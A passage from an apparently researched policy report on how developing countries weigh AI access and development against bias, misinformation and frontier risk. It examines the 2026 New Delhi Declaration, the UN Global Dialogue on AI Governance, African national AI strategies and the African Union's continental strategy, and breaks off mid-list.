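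The 2023 paper by Abungu and colleagues is mainly a reply to this objection. They argue that some developing countries could have a hold over frontier AI through computing power, human labour and openly released models:

- A country that hosts large data centres could set conditions on what companies train there. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of capacity in India over ten years. However, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Iowa, and companies seemed to prefer training close to home. Abungu and colleagues also expect data centres to come because governments are desperate for investment, which would make it hard for those governments to impose conditions.
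- Developers pay people in developing countries to rate models' answers, and use the ratings in training. A government could regulate this work, but companies could move it elsewhere or use ratings from other AI systems instead.
- Programmers in India or Singapore could turn an openly released model into a more dangerous one. Their governments could demand risk assessments and, in serious cases, require approval before release. This would reduce a real risk at home, but give them no control over the original developer. Abungu and colleagues concede that it requires capable agencies, which most developing countries lack.

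A government could also make safety a condition of selling in its market, as the EU does. People can get round internet blocks, which weakens the threat of exclusion, but perhaps only partly, because hospitals, banks and ministries are unlikely to buy their software through a virtual private network. The size of the market matters more. A company would think hard before leaving India, but it might leave a small country, whose people would then lose the service. A regional bloc could bargain better, though it might face pressure from the US government.

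Developing countries have more experience of using diplomacy to gain influence. Besides the campaign on medicines, Abungu and colleagues cite the 2015 Paris climate agreement, under which developed countries should lead in cutting emissions across their economies and developing countries are only encouraged to move in that direction. India had pushed hard for this distinction. In both the medicines campaign and the Paris negotiations, developing countries won looser obligations for themselves. On frontier AI they would need to win tighter obligations for American and Chinese companies, which is much harder. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer parallel, because states without nuclear weapons have used its review conferences to press for a fairer balance. They have had some success, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons.

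Abungu and colleagues recognise that this influence could also make frontier AI more dangerous. If developing countries come to believe highly capable AI is essential to their growth, they may support weaker international rules or relax their privacy and labour laws to attract developers.

A country that hosts an AI summit has some say over what others discuss. India was the first "Global Majority" state to host a summit in the series that began at Bletchley, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025). Wiaterek and colleagues had hoped that India would renew attention to the risks of advanced systems, but the government put more emphasis on development.

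Barbados came closer to what supporters of this view wanted when it co-hosted the Bridgetown summit with the UN. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in the weeks before the summit, compared with three in 2017. Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, said that the summit had heeded a call from the leaders of Finland and Norway to control frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. At the close, Guterres urged governments to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, had helped to put frontier risk before the world's governments, but they had yet to agree on any limits for the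 companies that build the models.

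## The view that development and access come first

Much of what developing countries ask for in talks on AI is computing power, trained people, control over their data and a share of what the technology earns, rather than action on bias or frontier risk. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for these countries. Uruguay, speaking at the same meeting for the Group of 77 and China (2026), used almost the same words. The two statements are not really independent evidence, since developing countries set up the South Centre.

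The South Centre argues that most developing countries cannot yet build, govern or benefit from AI, and so risk depending on foreign systems, including some trained on their own national data. It asked for national control over training data, more money for infrastructure, partnerships to build capacity, mandatory technology transfer and support for open-source AI. It also asked for regulation to be compatible across borders without being uniform, and for developing countries to have a real part in setting standards, safety approaches and evaluations.

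None of the seven requests mentions bias or misinformation, though the one about data addresses data extraction. The last would give developing countries a say over safety tests, but the South Centre does not say what the tests should look for.

### Why access might come first

This view rests on two arguments that support different conclusions. The first is that AI could improve clinics, schools and farms, and that a country without the means to use it loses those gains every year. This argument supports putting development ahead of safety, but neither the South Centre nor the Group of 77 estimates the gains or weighs them against the harms.

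The other argument is that a country needs capacity before it can deal with any kind of risk. The South Centre wants to close capacity gaps, including gaps in the ability to "test, evaluate and verify AI systems." This argument seems right, but testing a clinic's chatbot is safety work, whichever budget pays for it. Orembo, who puts present harms first, asks for much the same institutions.

The order in which countries get AI tools and people who can check them also matters. If a health ministry gets a chatbot two years before it has anyone who can check it, patients bear the risk. The South Centre partly anticipates this problem when it says that access without the capability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion".

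Open-source AI and technology transfer could bring this view into conflict with worries about frontier risk. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and Abungu and colleagues feared that programmers could make an openly released model more dangerous. The conflict hardly arises for most of what developing countries need, such as a small translation model, but it would if "transfer" came to include the most capable systems.

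### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Civil society groups have tried to base the demand for access on a principle, "common but differentiated responsibilities", which comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. ITU's *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities* (2026) explains that every state has a duty to act on the climate because warming affects the whole planet. The duties differ because states have emitted different amounts in the past and have different means today. Developing countries have since invoked the principle in talks on biodiversity and on financing for development.

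The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission from a civil society coalition, asks governments to make the principle a "ground norm" of international AI governance. The coalition set out its reasons more fully in a joint statement with another coalition, the Global South Alliance, which CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation, republished. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

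1. AI affects everyone, and its supply chains cross borders.
2. A few American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity.
3. Poorer countries provide low-paid data work, minerals, land, energy and water, while rules on trade, tax and intellectual property move wealth from them to richer countries.
4. Governments should therefore make global commitments to pay for AI infrastructure and models in developing countries.

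One proposal is a publicly funded "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries finance together. It would link research centres through a central hub and provide computing power to researchers in developing countries.

In its notice for a debate on the principle, held in Geneva in July 2026, the forum concedes that applying it to digital cooperation "may just be an analogy". The analogy is imperfect because scientists can measure a country's emissions in tonnes, but there is no agreed measure of what a country owes for AI. An American power station also uses up some of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon, which leaves less for everyone else, whereas an American data centre does not obviously use up anything that Kenya would otherwise have, except perhaps scarce chips. The case for payment therefore depends mostly on step 3, and on how much wealth the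 supply chain takes from poorer countries.

The principle may fit frontier risk better. A few companies build models that could hurt people anywhere, so it seems fair for their home countries to pay for most of the testing and share the results. But "differentiated" could also come to mean looser rules for developing countries. Looser rules for software that helps people design biological agents would leave open the gap that Adan warned about.

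China poses a further difficulty. It has negotiated alongside developing countries in climate talks since the 1990s, but it should be among the countries that pay if the forum is right about who dominates AI.

Governments have insisted on the principle less than the forum has. In December 2025 Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that a UN review of digital policy did not mention it, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). At the same meeting the United States objected even to references to the UN's scientific panel on AI. Seven months later, neither the group nor the South Centre invoked the principle in its statement to the Global Dialogue. The group asked for "innovative voluntary financing options", which would not require anyone to pay.

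### The New Delhi Declaration as a test

India had a good opportunity to write this view into an international agreement when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven pillars:

- **Democratizing AI resources.** Governments recognised the importance of affordable access to AI and took note of a charter on spreading it.
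- **Economic growth and social good.** They supported wide adoption, including open-source applications "where appropriate", and noted a platform for copying successful uses from one region to another.
- **Secure and trusted AI.** They called secure, trustworthy and robust systems the foundation of public trust.
- **Science.** They favoured removing barriers to research infrastructure and noted a network of scientific institutions.
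- **Access for social empowerment.** They noted a platform for exchanging lessons about adoption.
- **Human capital.** They backed AI literacy, retraining and the training of public officials.
- **Resilience, innovation and efficiency.** They called for systems that use less energy.

The pillar on trust has two short paragraphs. In the first, governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and policies that allow innovation while promoting the public interest. They added that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects" better. In the second, they recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can adapt.

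The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "bias", "misinformation", "frontier" or "human rights". It also doesn't mention data extraction, since the word "data" never appears. Its closest term to frontier risk is "security", but that could mean preventing AI-assisted cyberattacks or merely keeping hackers out of a company's model.

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts references to "AI safety" in the main declaration of each summit, finding 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The New Delhi summit still addressed safety. A working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an "AI Safety Commons", apparently the same project that the declaration calls the Trusted AI Commons, and research institutions launched a network on trustworthy AI there.

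The declaration therefore fits the view that access is the real priority, and fits badly with the popular claim that developing countries want to discuss bias and misinformation instead of frontier risk. But it provides little access. It includes none of the financing, mandatory technology transfer or national control over data that the South Centre later requested, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The charter on spreading AI resources is also voluntary, and only 25 countries and organisations endorsed it. Many more endorsed the declaration, which only takes note of the charter.

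People who hold this view still saw some value in the summit. In a South Centre policy brief, *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, Narayanan and Danish (2026) wanted the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue to build on the summit's momentum.

### Who endorsed it

News reports gave different totals because governments kept joining and because some counts included two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. On 21 February Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, announced 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The later figures come from the list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi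 Declaration* (2026) and from the foreign ministry's latest list.

| Date in 2026 | Countries | Organisations | Total | New endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | 86 | 2 | 88 | |
| Between 21 and 24 February | 87 | 2 | 89 | Bangladesh |
| 24 February | 89 | 2 | 91 | Costa Rica, Guatemala |
| By the end of April | 90 | 2 | 92 | Colombia |

The "91 nations" in the Free Press Journal's headline were thus 89 nations and two organisations. One of the essays by Singh and colleagues gives 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, which counts the two organisations twice.

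Of the 90 endorsing countries, 41 are members of the Group of 77, not counting China. That is nearly four times as many as signed at Bletchley, but fewer than a third of the group. South Africa, Nigeria, Barbados and Uruguay, which speaks for the group, did not endorse the text, perhaps only because they sent nobody with authority to sign. More than half of the endorsing countries, including every member of the G7, are outside the group, so the text is poor evidence of what developing countries would have written by themselves.

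### What the companies promised

At the summit, AI companies made separate promises called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues count 13 signatories, and The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists 11 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, along with four Indian developers. Both promises are voluntary.

The companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems, so that governments can see how AI is affecting jobs, skills and productivity. The Asia Group says the first results are due by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. A labour ministry in a country with few statistics on informal work might find this useful. But the companies hold the data and decide how to group it, and usage figures will show little about people who lost work to AI but never used it.

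They also agreed to strengthen tests of how well their systems work across languages and cultures, particularly under-represented ones. This is probably the summit's most useful result for people who worry about deployment risk, although the Indian ministry presented it as a performance issue. The ministry said companies and governments would work together on datasets and benchmarks, with "flexibility" over methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

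Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the promise the first of its kind and a "massive step forward" but worry that it could become a box-ticking exercise. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Developers often translate tests from English, and a translated health test may leave out questions that patients in India need to ask about tuberculosis, which is far more common there than in most Western countries. Bhatia and colleagues want local experts to help design the tests, independent evaluators to run them and companies to publish the results.

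Effectiveness is also narrower than safety. A company could keep its promise by checking that a chatbot answers school questions in Tamil, without checking whether it refuses requests in Tamil for help with a weapon.

### Was the declaration too generic?

The declaration contains nothing that a person wrongly refused a loan by a lender's software could rely on. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, found the operational details thin and wrote that the text "sidestepped" the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in a few economies and companies. The second criticism is more damaging for a summit about access. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control urgently in the corridors, but that none of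 this reached the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, was more hopeful and called it "a good sign" that companies had made any commitments.

India's government mostly answered by pointing to the breadth of support. Vaishnaw said the scale and diversity of participation showed global confidence in India's approach, and the government noted that earlier summits, including Paris, had failed to reach consensus. Vaishnaw had also spoken at the opening about finding "collective solutions for mitigating risks", but none of these statements explained how the declaration would protect anyone.

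A better defence is that the United States would probably not have signed a more specific text. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI in a speech at the summit. Two months earlier, at the UN, American diplomats had objected that references to disinformation and hate speech threatened free speech. If India wanted an American signature, which the Paris statement had lacked, leaving out misinformation was an obvious concession. The omission therefore does not show that India or the other developing countries considered misinformation unimportant.

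India's gains in access came mainly from deals outside the declaration. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology within two years. Much of it probably comes from Indian conglomerates. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and minerals. António Guterres proposed a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, for countries without conglomerates or markets as large as India's.

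Kratsios suggested that developing countries build on American technology instead. "Complete technological self-containment is unrealistic," Kratsios said, which is true for nearly every country. But building on American technology would also deepen the dependence that the South Centre warns about, because cheap access to a foreign model does not include control over whether it stays on. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told the summit that every government and hospital needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button" of the systems it uses.

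### Red lines as well as development

Civil society groups in developing countries share much of this agenda, but they also want bans. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an April submission, supports the Global Fund and help with capacity-building. It also asks governments to agree on "AI red lines", meaning uses that are unacceptable because of their risks to human rights, democracy and society. The alliance fears "ethics dumping", in which companies test experimental systems in countries without rules against them.

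These red lines have little to do with frontier risk. In their joint statement, the alliance and the Global Digital Justice Forum seek a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of AI that seriously threatens human rights. Their examples are spyware, social scoring, autonomous weapons and systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features. A fairly ordinary model can run most of these. The ministers in Seoul had a different kind of limit in mind, for models that help people make biological weapons or that evade human oversight. The alliance asks the UN to move beyond a "narrow focus on 'AI safety'" and "hypothetical future risks", which puts it close to Orembo on harm and the South Centre on money.

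The forum's position is harder to classify because its main complaint is about exploitation, but the rules it wants could also cover frontier models. It cites the International AI Safety Report and says that voluntary safety commitments have failed. It wants mandatory risk assessments before high-risk systems are deployed, audits afterwards, and a precautionary approach to AI development itself.

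The Group of 77 described transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias and discrimination as "essential", and it mentioned "information integrity", but it gave each only a few words before returning to the support countries need to put such principles into practice. It asked for full respect for national sovereignty and "policy space", and did not call for a moratorium or for binding rules on companies.

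Some of its members also resist the human rights language that the red lines depend on. At the UN meeting in December 2025, Iran objected that human rights provisions went beyond the agreed mandate of the digital review, and Saudi Arabia defended each state's right to make rules that suit its own culture. A moratorium on spyware and remote biometric recognition would restrict police and intelligence agencies in developing countries as well as the companies that sell to them.

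## What governments say they are worried about

The Group of 77 speaks for more than 130 governments, so its statements tend to leave out whatever its members disagree about. The members' own strategies and speeches are better evidence of what each government worries about.

### African strategies and speeches

Iluobe and Selvan collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also collected AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the African Union. They read every document in full and scored it by hand, because they judged the collection too small and too mixed in length, genre and language for software that sorts texts by topic.

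They scored each strategy on four dimensions:

- **Tone:** enthusiastic, cautious or "instrumental", which means treating AI as a tool for development that needs managing.
- **Development emphasis:** how far the document presents AI as a way to transform the economy and modernise public services.
- **Safety:** how prominent ethics, governance and risk management are.
- **Framework depth:** whether the document sets out institutions, monitoring and enforcement, or only aspirations.

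They also scored each government's public statements. They called governments that talked mainly about growth "development champions", those that stressed ethics and regulation "governance advocates", and those that did both "strategic balancers".

| | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Posture in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Cautious | High | High | Advocate |
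| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium | Balancer |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Advocate |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Advocate |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium | Balancer |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium | Balancer |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low | Champion |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high | Advocate |
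| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low | Champion |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low | Champion |
| Benin | Instrumental | Low | – | – |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | – | – |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | – | – |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | – | – |
| Uganda | – | – | Low | Champion |

All 14 strategies place a high emphasis on development, so the table leaves it out. Emphasis on safety is high in two, medium-high in five, medium in one and low in six. Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Nigeria's government links AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's wants the country to become a hub for the continent.

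African governments mostly want AI, and six of the 14 strategies contain little about any kind of risk, whether bias or biological weapons. The popular claim that bias and misinformation come first is therefore wrong, at least in Africa.

Ten of the governments and bodies have both speeches and strategies in the study. Four of them (Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia) scored lower on safety in their speeches than in their strategies, and only South Africa scored higher. This fits Iluobe and Selvan's warning that strategies often contain aspirations that a government cannot yet carry out. The lower scores may also reflect the audience, since a president at an investment conference has little reason to dwell on discrimination.

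### Present harms and structural risks

A strategy with long chapters on ethics and data protection could get a high safety score without mentioning frontier models. Nigeria's strategy, one of the two with a high score, has a formal framework for assessing and categorising risks, but that does not show which risks its officials take most seriously.

Iluobe and Selvan found that when African governments did discuss risks, they overwhelmingly meant immediate ones: disinformation, data privacy, algorithmic bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little about concentrated power, the erosion of democracy, dependence on foreign technology, or increasingly capable frontier systems. This is good evidence that African governments mostly mean present harms when they talk about AI risk, which is a narrower claim than the popular one.

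One suggested practical reason for the focus on disinformation and privacy violations is that they have identifiable victims and fit into laws that governments already know how to write. The victims include politicians, whom deepfakes often target. It is much harder to say what a Zambian ministry should do about an American company becoming too powerful.

The finding about structural risks is less certain than the one about development. The scores do not separate proximate from structural safety, so readers cannot count how many strategies mention structural safety. Kenya's strategy discusses data colonialism and the power of large platforms, which look similar to the dependence and concentrated power that Iluobe and Selvan call structural. They also write that Morocco has stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion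 that structural risks seemingly get "no attention at all". The strategies probably do omit models that deceive their testers or escape human control, but it is less certain that they omit dependence on foreign technology.

The study has other weaknesses. Iluobe and Selvan scored a small sample by hand and do not report whether a second reader would have given the same scores. They left out some speeches because of language and translation problems. Some of their descriptions do not match their tables. For example, they group Ethiopia with the countries that focus on adoption, although its strategy scores medium-high on safety. Most African states have no AI strategy, so Iluobe and Selvan call the countries they studied the continent's "most engaged actors" and suspect that the rest pay even less attention to safety.

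### From words to activity

Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed "any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability", a figure that covers what governments have done rather than what they have written.

The figure appears to come from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey by the research centre where Segun and Adams work. Researchers in each country looked for evidence of laws, policies and other initiatives under common headings, including "safety, accuracy and reliability". Eleven countries out of 41 would give 26.8%. The first edition of the index covered the two years to November 2023, so if this is the source, the figure is older than the African Union's 2024 strategy and several of the national strategies that Iluobe and Selvan read.

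Nearly three-quarters of the states did not meet even the low standard of "any concrete activity". The category is broad enough that a standard for the accuracy of medical software could count, though a law against biased hiring tools might belong under another heading. The percentage therefore shows that few governments had started any work on technical safety, but not whether they preferred to work on bias. Inaction is also not limited to Africa. Segun and colleagues note that, according to the same index, most countries worldwide lack ways to protect human rights that AI puts at risk.

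### What governments ranked first at the UN

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, provides evidence from other regions too. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the UN's page on the Dialogue. The organisers had asked governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups for written submissions beforehand, and received more than 1,500.

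The form asked each respondent to choose up to four priorities from seven themes, which the Global Digital Justice Forum reproduced in its submission:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity-building
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- interoperability, meaning how well different countries' rules work together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
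- open-source software, open data and open models

Governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Most other groups put safety first.

This supports the view that governments care most about development and access, although ITU did not separate rich governments from poor ones. It is much weaker evidence about bias and frontier risk, because the form had no box for either. Someone worried about a racist hiring tool could have ticked safety, social implications, human rights or transparency. Governments could also choose both capacity-building and safety, so ranking one first did not mean rejecting the other.

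The split between governments and everyone else is not simply one between poor and rich countries. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Many of the people who put safety first must therefore live in the same regions as governments that put capacity first. They also meant different things by safety. The Global Digital Justice Forum, for example, chose safety although its main complaint is economic exploitation.

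Aneja and Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, think the governments' ranking is a mistake. They object to the assumption that more access to AI is always good and that a lack of access is mainly a gap to fill. They think this assumption obscures who profits when a "brittle and risky" technology spreads, and whether AI works in development projects at all. They also note that the organisers listed the themes of opportunities and capacity before safety and human rights.

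### What delegates said about safety

The Dialogue's session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, held on its second morning, gave any delegate worried about frontier risk an obvious chance to raise it. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, shows that representatives of seven developing countries spoke. Bangladesh, Brazil, Ethiopia, Pakistan and South Africa spoke from the floor, an adviser from the UAE's foreign ministry sat on a panel, and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, was one of the two co-chairs.

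The table sorts what they said. For Costa Rica it uses only the minister's opening remarks, because the closing ones summarised other people's.

| Concern | Who raised it |
|---|---|
| A say in international rules, or freedom to make their own | All seven |
| Fragmented or incompatible rules | Bangladesh, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ethiopia, South Africa, UAE |
| Lack of capacity or unequal access to technology | Brazil, Costa Rica, Ethiopia, Pakistan |
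| Human oversight | Bangladesh, Brazil, Pakistan, South Africa |
| Bias or discrimination | Bangladesh, Brazil, South Africa |
| Misinformation or manipulation | Bangladesh, Brazil, South Africa |
| Cybersecurity | Bangladesh, Costa Rica, South Africa |
| Neglected languages and cultures | Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Pakistan |
| AI agents that act across several systems | Costa Rica |
| Data extraction | Nobody |
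| Biological weapons, or models that escape human control | Nobody |

Their most common worry was who makes the rules. Pakistan's delegate said that a few states and firms set the standards for trustworthy AI through institutes in which most of the world has no voice, and that "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess". Pakistan therefore wanted AI safety to include the capacity to evaluate AI, which combines the demand for access with the demand for protection. Brazil's delegate wanted developing countries to help write the rules instead of just following them.

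Bogantes Zamora said that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The minister also cited an estimate from the UN's scientific panel that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance.

Bangladesh most closely fit the common view that developing countries focus on bias and misinformation. Its delegate spoke of biased training data, misinformation, violence against women, the abuse of children and deepfakes. But in the same short speech, the delegate also raised cyberattacks, poisoned training data and systems whose reasoning nobody can interpret, and called for binding legal obligations. South Africa's delegate named bias, misinformation and cybersecurity threats in a single sentence, then turned to the need for better coordination and the use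 of AI in defence.

When Brazil's delegate said that humans must keep "final control", the speaker evidently had deployment risk in mind rather than frontier risk, since the examples that followed were decisions about jobs, credit, health care, education and public services. Costa Rica's concerns were closer to frontier risk. Bogantes Zamora wanted AI agents, which can act for people across several platforms, to have verifiable identities, machine-readable permissions and a reliable way to revoke them. These measures would help to stop an agent that misbehaved for any reason.

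The UAE's adviser worried that regulators do not agree on which systems are "high-risk" and have no shared system for reporting failures, so a regulator may never hear of an accident that has already happened abroad. The adviser added that a country may supervise AI strictly in banking, because it already supervises banks, and hardly at all in a field with no regulator.

Nobody from a developing country mentioned models that help with biological weapons or evade human control. Delegates from rich countries did not mention biological weapons either. Only the British minister and the French delegate referred to the dangers of the most capable models, and only briefly. Latvia's delegate spent most of a statement on disinformation in training data and on how poorly AI serves a language with two million speakers. Lithuania's delegate talked about cyberattacks and disinformation. Only the lead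 writer of the International AI Safety Report warned about biological weapons. On this evidence, governments of all kinds talk less about extreme risks than specialists do.

Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as absent from the event. Its participation would have made the contrast sharper.

Seven speakers are a small sample, and the session's full title included "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", which explains why so many of them discussed incompatible rules. Ethiopia's delegate had spoken the day before in a session on access. The co-chairs also called on Botswana, Iran, Oman and Togo, but nobody came forward. A speaker for an Indian research centre replaced a colleague, Geetha Raju, who could not get a visa in time.

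One of the seven, Bogantes Zamora, went further two months later in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, written with Finlay (2026), who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI. They wrote that developers should publish their safety protocols and release new systems only after independent tests against agreed capability thresholds. They also proposed a common safety baseline that would draw on human rights law and the promises frontier companies made in Seoul. By then, the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, citing loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism. The two wrote that these warnings did not surprise them.

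### What survived into the joint texts

Texts issued on behalf of more governments tend to name fewer hazards. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports that the statement Uruguay read out for the Group of 77 and China does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Yet Uruguay's own statement called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The omission from the group's statement is therefore poor evidence of Uruguay's views, and presumably of other members' views.

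Rich countries' statements differed too. Japan's did not mention human rights, while those of the EU and Australia did. The article found that the most promising recurring theme in the statements was universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it.

The Dialogue's own co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw agreement emerging in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's page on the Co-Chairs' Summary sets out:

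- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments must consider human rights throughout a system's life, and especially the protection of children.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a place for all countries to cooperate.

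The second and fourth areas match what developing countries said in the safety session, but general phrases about "risks" and "implications" have replaced specific mentions of bias, misinformation and frontier risk. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* also highlights the calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, particularly so that developing countries can shape AI and not just use it.

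Child protection gained the most from the summary. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that the subject stood out there, although only Bangladesh's speaker, among the seven in the safety session, had raised the abuse of children. It also came up in other sessions, and hardly any government would object to it. A summary of common ground favours such topics over those that a few delegations care about intensely, so it is weak evidence of any government's first priority.

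### India, Brazil and Malaysia

Some strategies outside Africa differ from the African pattern. India's electronics and IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They list both discrimination and loss of control among the risks India should prepare for, along with malicious use, lack of transparency, systemic disruption and threats to national security. The guidelines also give India's AI Safety Institute a role in testing and research, and propose a national database of AI incidents.

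The guidelines still put development first. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint", and they advise against a separate AI law for now. But they also list loss of control among India's concerns, which a reader could not tell from the New Delhi Declaration issued three months later. A summit text can therefore be a misleading guide to what a government is worried about.

The Brazilian government's AI plan for 2024 to 2028 budgeted about 23 billion reais, including 13.8 billion for innovation in business and 5.8 billion for infrastructure and research. Regulation and governance got 103 million, less than half of 1%. That share understates how much officials care about rules, which cost much less than supercomputers. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed a bill that would regulate AI mainly according to its uses, with stricter duties in areas such as hiring and health.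 Together, the plan and the bill suggest that Brazil's first priority is access and its second is deployment risk, which is roughly what the delegate said in Geneva.

Malaysia comes closest to fitting the popular claim. Its September 2024 National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics are voluntary and have seven principles: fairness; reliability, safety and control; privacy and security; inclusiveness; transparency; accountability; and human benefit and happiness. Most of these concern how people build and use ordinary systems. Singapore, a much richer neighbour, has gone further. It called for more research on safety and alignment in its 2024 framework for generative AI, and added a framework for AI agents in January 2026.

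A study launched in Geneva around the time of the Dialogue looked for common ground on extreme risks. It compared the United States, China, the EU and South Korea with Brazil, India, South Africa and the UAE. The Geneva office of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports that the areas of convergence included measuring frontier models, testing them before release, protecting their weights and reporting incidents. Convergence on paper does not mean that each country has a working programme, but it would be odd if the four developing countries cared only about bias and misinformation.

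### What leaders said at the General Assembly

By September 2026, AI had become a routine subject for heads of government. Global Issues quoted Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, as saying that 135 leaders had raised concerns about it at that month's General Assembly.

Many of those leaders must have come from developing countries. About 60 of the UN's 193 member states are outside the Group of 77, so even if all of them raised AI, and each country had one speaker, more than 70 of the 135 leaders would have represented members of the group.

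Gill's total of 135 does not distinguish between leaders' worries. It counts a president who feared that AI would destroy call-centre jobs the same as one who feared a biological attack, and a single sentence the same as a whole speech on the subject. Support for a specific measure was much narrower. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. Governments may have had other reasons not to sign, such as doubts about the wording, so the gap between 135 and 32 does not measure how many leaders were worried about something else.

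## What developing countries' joint bodies work on

When developing countries cooperate with one another, they choose the subject themselves, so their joint bodies should be a better guide to their priorities than summits that Britain or France hosted. Setting up a joint body also takes money and staff, unlike giving a speech.

### The African Union

In July 2024, ministers from the African Union, which has 55 members, adopted its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra. Officials had drafted it with technical support from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The strategy covers 2025 to 2030, according to the OECD's policy database entry, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

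Only one of the strategy's five focus areas is about risk. The others are using AI for development, building infrastructure and skills, attracting investment, and working with other countries.

The strategy's summary of AI's dangers begins with bias in training data and discrimination against women, migrants, children and disabled people. It then lists lost jobs, harm to indigenous knowledge and unclear liability when a machine takes over a person's task. For generative AI, it adds disinformation, surveillance, and violations of privacy and copyright. On its own, this summary would support the popular claim about Africa, but the rest of the strategy counts against it.

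The section on "AI Safety and Security" gives a different impression. It describes a safe system mainly as a secure one, which outsiders cannot break into and whose operators find and contain breaches quickly. It then lists three groups of threats:

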